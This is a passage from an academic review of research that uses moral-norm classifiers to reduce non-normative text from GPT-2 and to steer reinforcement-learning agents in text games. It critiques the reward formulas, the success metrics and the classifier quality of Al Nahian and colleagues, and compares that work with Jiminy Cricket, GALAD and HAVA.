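Al Nahian and colleagues present the strip as an alternative to much larger collections such as Moral Stories, which uses free-form norms like "It is wrong to disparage a classmate". They consider these norms too specific and prefer a short list of general principles, which they think is easier to learn. However, general principles give less guidance. An agent could act on a norm about returning borrowed sugar, but it would have to work out what "respect" requires.

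They also criticise Delphi, which was trained on 1.7 million judgements. The criticism of its sources has support. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) found that every dataset behind Delphi took at least some of its situations from Reddit, and that three relied heavily on a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi moral questionnaires designed for people, its answers resembled those of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, a group much like the workers who had supplied the judgements. Delphi also labelled 11 of 16 harmless but unusual actions as wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad.

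Delphi's judgements sometimes indicate the kind of fault, so the complaint that it names no principle is only partly fair. In examples from *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), it labels throwing a metal ball "dangerous" and throwing a meatball "rude".

They also make a good case for collecting many people's judgements of simple situations, which leaves less room for the researchers' own values than choosing principles in advance. Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy on unseen judgements with 0.1% of its training examples, at most about 1,700, and 93.2% with the full set, which cut errors roughly in half. The 86.9% figure is encouraging for a corpus as small as the strip, although Delphi was built on a model with 11 billion parameters that had already trained on common-sense questions.

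In one of their tests, variety mattered more than volume. A set that mixed bare actions such as "speaking" with detailed ones such as "speaking loudly in a library" gave 89.7%, while a set of bare actions alone, seven times as large, gave 87.1%. This supports choosing examples carefully, but not necessarily choosing them from a single comic strip.

The strip's source, an edited children's magazine, is still unusual. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (Vida, Simon and Lauscher, 2023) surveyed 92 papers on morality in language processing and found that 32 used Twitter data and nine used Reddit. The magazine has its own point of view, but that view is consistent and openly stated. The group gave up some of that advantage when it added principles, because it used GPT-4o to determine why the boy the editors had chosen was right.

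Whether that matters depends on how well language models label moral content. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) compared three large models with nearly 700 annotators at detecting five broad moral concerns, such as care and fairness, in over 100,000 texts. The models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. On average, they missed 19.4% of moral content, while people missed 52.7%, but the models raised somewhat more false alarms (16.1% against 10.1%). However, the method treats the model as one more annotator when estimating the right answers. The news texts had only about 1.3 human labels each, so the model's label weighed heavily there.

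Smaller prompted models did worse in the study by Trager and colleagues, who scored them against the majority vote of trained annotators. On comments about care, two models with about eight billion parameters had F1 scores of at most 0.44 from prompts alone, while fine-tuned BERT scored 0.62. Size doesn't fully explain performance, since Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged 75.2% of actions in Moral Stories correctly, while five much smaller fine-tuned models scored between 79% and 82%. A modest corpus can therefore still be useful for fine-tuning, particularly if people choose its labels without first seeing a model's answer.

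## Experiments on behaviour: steering text generators and agents

To use a normative classifier as a prior, a designer has to use its labels to influence how a system writes text or chooses actions. Riedl's group tried this with text first. Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) penalised GPT-2 for writing sentences that a classifier labelled non-normative, as described in the final version of their study, *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*.

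### Penalising GPT-2

They fine-tuned copies of a small GPT-2 on *Plotto*, on the science fiction summaries and on ROCstories, a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday events such as going for a jog. Each copy then continued sentences from its own collection, and a classifier gave every continuation a label *C*, either 1 (normative) or 0 (non-normative). A language model normally trains by reducing its loss, which is high when the model gives the correct next word a low probability. Peng and colleagues raised the loss for non-normative sentences:

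sentence loss = average word loss × (1 + *ρβ*(1 − *C*))

Here *ρ* sets the strength of the penalty and *β* reduces it a little with each round of training. The paper doesn't fully explain why this discourages bad sentences. Reducing the loss on a word makes the model more likely to write it, and the paper doesn't specify which words count as correct in a sentence that GPT-2 made up. Still, the output did change. At least three crowd workers rated each sentence, and neutral sentences counted as normative.

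| Collection | Non-normative before | Non-normative after | Sentences per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday stories | 58% | 23% | 50 |
| *Plotto* | 73% | 53% | 50 |
| Science fiction | 27% | 18% | 300 |

The text stayed about as predictable as before, so the penalty probably didn't make it less fluent. With about 50 sentences per model, the 20-point drop on *Plotto* has a margin of error of about 19 points.

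The classifier trained on the *Goofus & Gallant* comic strip transferred poorly to everyday stories, so Peng and colleagues collected new labels and trained a separate classifier for them. The largest drop in the table, which was for everyday stories, was therefore achieved without the comic strip. For the other two collections, they fine-tuned the comic-trained classifier on labelled examples from each collection before using it. The study has no comparison model that went through the extra training without the penalty, so it is unclear how much of the change the classifier caused.

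The same method worked with a classifier for toxic language, but the effect depended on how much of GPT-2's training data was toxic. When GPT-2 had trained only on toxic comments, the penalty cut the share of output that people rated toxic from 57% to 31%. When half the comments were toxic, the share fell from 33% to 29%, which could easily be chance with 200 sentences per model. The penalty may therefore have less effect on an ordinary model than on one trained on bad examples.

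### Three small worlds

In their 2021 preprint on agents (a journal version followed in 2024), Al Nahian and colleagues tested whether the prior could change a reinforcement learning agent's behaviour. They built three worlds in TextWorld, a framework for games in which the player reads descriptions and types commands. They simplified the games so that an agent could recognise its situation from the names of places and things, and choose from a list of available commands.

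The classifier labels sentences, so 50 crowd workers described how someone in the agent's role would carry out each command. For a shopper told to "eat carrot", the preprint's example is "He ate the carrot but it was gross." Each command had three descriptions, and the program picked one at random at every step. The classifier had been trained only on the comic strip.

In Playground World, the agent belongs to a sports team and has to put on its gear, join a team meeting and go out to play. It can also help its teammates, interrupt them or make fun of them, but none of this advances the task. The agent can therefore earn the full environmental reward, which is given only for the task, without doing any of these things.

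In Superhero World, the agent has to get information about a bank robbery and then stop it. It can beat the informant and shoot the robbers, or it can do the informant a favour and persuade the robbers to surrender. Both routes succeed, but the violent one is shorter, so good conduct conflicts with efficiency.

In Clerk World, the agent works in a post office, where it earns a small reward for each form it finds and stamps, and a larger one for finishing. Each time it helps or talks to a customer or colleague, it loses the chance to earn the reward for one form. No action is obviously bad, so the agent chooses between doing the job and being helpful.

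### Three ways to use the classifier

The baseline agent learned from the environmental reward alone. It had two neural networks: an actor that scored each available action and a critic that estimated how much reward would follow. The agent turned the actor's scores into probabilities and used them to pick an action at random.

Al Nahian and colleagues added the classifier in three ways. It produces two numbers for each description, *L*_norm for normative and *L*_non for non-normative. Either can be negative, and a higher number means more confidence in that label. The agent called GG-pos trains on the reward

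*R* = *R*_env × *L*_norm

where *R*_env is the environmental reward. GG-mix uses both numbers:

*R* = *R*_env × (*L*_norm − *L*_non)

GG-shaped leaves the reward unchanged and uses policy shaping, which adjusts the agent's choice of action directly. It multiplies the actor's score for each action *a*, written *L_a*, by the same difference:

*L′_a* = *L_a* × (*L*_norm − *L*_non)

All four agents eventually earned the full environmental reward in Playground World and Superhero World. In Playground World, about 40% of the actions GG-pos and GG-shaped took counted as normative, while the baseline learned that such actions were unnecessary. In Superhero World, the baseline favoured the violent route. GG-pos and GG-mix took the peaceful route almost every time, and GG-shaped took it more than half the time.

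In Clerk World, the baseline, GG-pos and GG-mix hardly ever helped anyone. Only GG-shaped continued to help, and it earned about 40% of the highest environmental score observed. Al Nahian and colleagues concluded that policy shaping handles complicated trade-offs better.

### Problems with the formulas

The printed formulas suggest a simpler explanation for the failure of GG-pos and GG-mix. They multiply the environmental reward by the classifier score, so helping a customer, which earns no environmental reward, earns no normative reward either. The preprint instead attributes the result to a normative reward too small to make up for the lost forms, as if the program had added the two rewards. It warns that sums of rewards are hard to tune, but reports no results for an agent trained on a summed reward.

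Multiplication makes more sense in Superhero World, where completing a subtask earns a reward that the classifier can scale up or down. It doesn't explain why GG-pos helped its teammates in Playground World, since helping earned no reward either. Perhaps the code differs from the formulas, or something other than the normative reward caused the behaviour.

Negative numbers cause a worse problem. If GG-mix receives a negative environmental reward for an action that the classifier also scores as non-normative, the two minus signs cancel and the agent gets a positive reward. The same can happen in policy shaping, because the actor's scores can be negative too. Take an invented clerk with three options:

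| Action | Actor's score | Classifier's difference | Product | Probability before shaping | Probability after shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal from the till | −2 | −1.5 | 3 | 4% | 88% |
| Stamp a form | 1 | 1 | 1 | 84% | 12% |
| Help a customer | −1 | 2 | −2 | 11% | 1% |

Both the actor and the classifier give stealing a low score, yet shaping makes it the most likely action. Helping becomes less likely *because* the classifier scores it highly.

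Adding 3 to each of the actor's scores would leave the probabilities before shaping unchanged, since only the differences between scores matter. But after shaping, the clerk would now stamp about half the time, help about half the time, and almost never steal. The result depends on an arbitrary feature of the actor network. Adding the classifier's score to the actor's would avoid this, as would multiplying probabilities, which are never negative. The preprint doesn't mention the problem or any safeguard against it in the code.

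The preprint also suggests that a designer could scale the classifier's output to control how often GG-shaped acts normatively. But doubling the output doubles every product, so the ranking of actions stays the same and the agent just picks the top one more often. Scaling therefore gives no direct control over the balance between the task and the norms.

### What counted as normative

The measure of success was the number of normative actions divided by the number of normative and task-oriented actions together. The preprint counts an action as task-oriented if it belongs to the shortest solution, and as normative if it is any other available action that doesn't make the agent fail. Read literally, this makes annoying a teammate in Playground World normative, and in Clerk World it could include standing still. (For Superhero World, the group compared normative actions with non-normative ones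 instead, which is a better test.)

An agent could therefore score higher on this measure just by doing its job less well. This matters for GG-shaped, which chooses almost at random when the classifier's two numbers are nearly equal, because every product is then close to zero. A more random clerk would stamp fewer forms and do more of everything else, much as GG-shaped did. The preprint notes that the later fall in GG-shaped's environmental reward in Clerk World did not come from an increase in normative actions. The study didn't include a control agent shaped by a classifier with random outputs, which would have helped settle the question.

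The classifier's scores add to the doubt. The preprint lists its average confidence in each label for 36 actions:

| Action | Normative | Non-normative |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Pay attention in the meeting | 0.331 | 0.208 |
| Ignore the meeting | 0.320 | 0.190 |
| Persuade robbers to surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 |
| Shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
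| Aid | 0.360 | 0.250 |
| Stamp | 0.361 | 0.271 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

The classifier rated only five of the 36 actions as more non-normative than normative: beating the informant and walking north, south, east or west. It scored annoying teammates almost as high as helping them, and shooting the robbers slightly higher than talking them round. In Clerk World, it gave helping people and stamping forms similar scores, but scored walking much lower than either. The clerk has to walk around to find forms, so GG-shaped's low task score may partly reflect this bias against walking rather than a choice to help. The table can't fully explain what any agent did, because it averages scores over several descriptions and the agents used the unnormalised scores, but it does show that the comic-trained classifier was poor at identifying good actions in these worlds.

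The wording of action descriptions also affected the agent's behaviour. Al Nahian and colleagues trained GG-mix in Superhero World three times, with the same actions but a different fixed set of descriptions each time. With two of the sets, the agent strongly favoured normative actions. With the other, the classifier mislabelled some actions and the agent mixed good and bad ones. The group takes this as a reminder that norms are subjective and depend on how people describe an action. That is partly true, but a crowd worker's mild description of a shooting doesn't make the shooting acceptable. An agent that wrote its own descriptions might even learn to describe bad actions in acceptable terms.

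The experiments' evidence that this classifier made agents considerate is therefore weaker than their evidence that a classifier can change an agent's behaviour. Superhero World provides the strongest support because its agents chose between clearly better and clearly worse ways of finishing the same job.

### Moral classifiers in larger games

In 2021, Al Nahian also worked on using policy shaping with natural-language advice instead of the normative classifier. Other researchers applied the idea of a moral classifier to much larger games.

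In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) annotated the source code of 25 commercial text adventures, marking harmful and helpful actions and grading their severity from 1 to 3. They called Al Nahian's worlds the most similar work but criticised their small size (12 locations, compared with 1,838 in the annotated games). They also found that 17.2% of the actions that earn points in expert playthroughs are immoral, so these games already contain the kind of conflict between reward and morality that Al Nahian's group had to design.

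Their agent learned a value *Q* for each action, an estimate of the reward that would follow. If a classifier trained on everyday moral scenarios scored an action's immorality above a threshold, the program subtracted 10 from *Q*, which in practice banned the action. Subtraction avoids the sign problem, because a penalty always makes an action less likely. Hendrycks and colleagues compared this with subtracting 0.5 from the reward, and repeated both tests with the true annotations in place of the classifier:

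| Method | Immorality per episode | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No moral guidance | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier, penalty on the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Classifier, penalty on the action's value | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| True annotations, penalty on the reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| True annotations, penalty on the action's value | 0.13 | 3.52% |

Shaping the choice of action worked better than changing the reward. This agrees with Al Nahian's conclusion and comes from a much sounder test. Shaping with the classifier cut immorality by 39% and barely reduced task performance. Shaping with the true annotations nearly eliminated immoral acts, so the main weakness was the classifier, which scored only 63.4% on a hard set of moral questions. However, all these agents completed less than 4% of the games, and good conduct might reduce performance more for an agent that could finish one.

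In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) applied the moral knowledge at an earlier stage. Their agent, GALAD, relies on a small language model to suggest actions. They trained that model on records of people and programs playing other games, giving less weight to examples that Delphi classified as bad. The model was then less likely to suggest harmful actions, and the agent could learn from the environmental reward alone.

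GALAD completed 3.76% of the games, compared with 3.62% for the next best agent. Its harm score was 1.26, 15% lower than the 1.48 scored by a version of Hendrycks's agent. The reported 25% reduction in harm is relative to progress in the game. Adding policy shaping to GALAD made its results slightly worse, and changing its reward made them much worse. Ammanabrolu and colleagues argue that both methods force an agent to solve two conflicting problems at once. The comparison isn't quite fair to shaping, because the shaped versions used a smaller moral model.

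They also showed crowd workers 210 annotated moments from the games, with the preceding turns for context. The workers agreed with the annotations only 67% of the time on whether an action was good or bad, so small differences between agents on this benchmark should be interpreted with some caution.

### Keeping norms separate from the task

*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) returns to multiplying rewards and fixes one of the flaws in GG-mix. It gives an agent a reputation *w* between 0 and 1 that drops when the agent breaks a norm and recovers gradually. It multiplies positive rewards by *w* but negative ones by 2 − *w*. An agent with a reputation of 0.2 that incurs a penalty of 10 therefore loses 18, whereas multiplying by *w* alone would have cut the loss to 2.

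Because a bad reputation lasts, misconduct reduces later rewards even when it earns nothing at the time. In a small grid where the shortest route crosses a lawn, the shortcut was worth 86 points when reputation recovered in four steps, compared with 67 for walking round, but −8 when recovery took ten steps. Reputation can't rise above 1, though, so this method wouldn't reward the clerk for helping customers either.

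Varys and colleagues also separate compulsory rules from learned social norms. In a traffic simulation, an agent with only the learned norms drove through a junction without stopping for other traffic, and one with only the rules accelerated aggressively. The agent with both took about as long to cross as the simulated human drivers. Al Nahian's classifier has only two labels, so it does not distinguish rules from norms.

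Knoks and Slavkovik, in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, also give a philosophical argument for keeping the two kinds of reward apart, which is that an agent needs a moral reward function distinct from its other goals before its actions can meaningfully be called morally right or wrong. They don't discuss Al Nahian's work, but GG-pos and GG-mix would fail this requirement because they merge both rewards into one number. GG-shaped keeps them apart until the agent chooses an action, although its classifier judges each action in isolation and the agent never learns to plan for good conduct.

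Knoks and Slavkovik add that a single moral number allows an action to be good in only one way. Sagar (2026), in *Patronus*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, replaces that number with five, one each for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A designer can give them different priorities and then use policy shaping to guide the agent. Sagar reports that in the Jiminy Cricket games these agents showed much less immoral behaviour than standard agents, with no loss of task performance, and that different priorities led to distinct patterns of behaviour.
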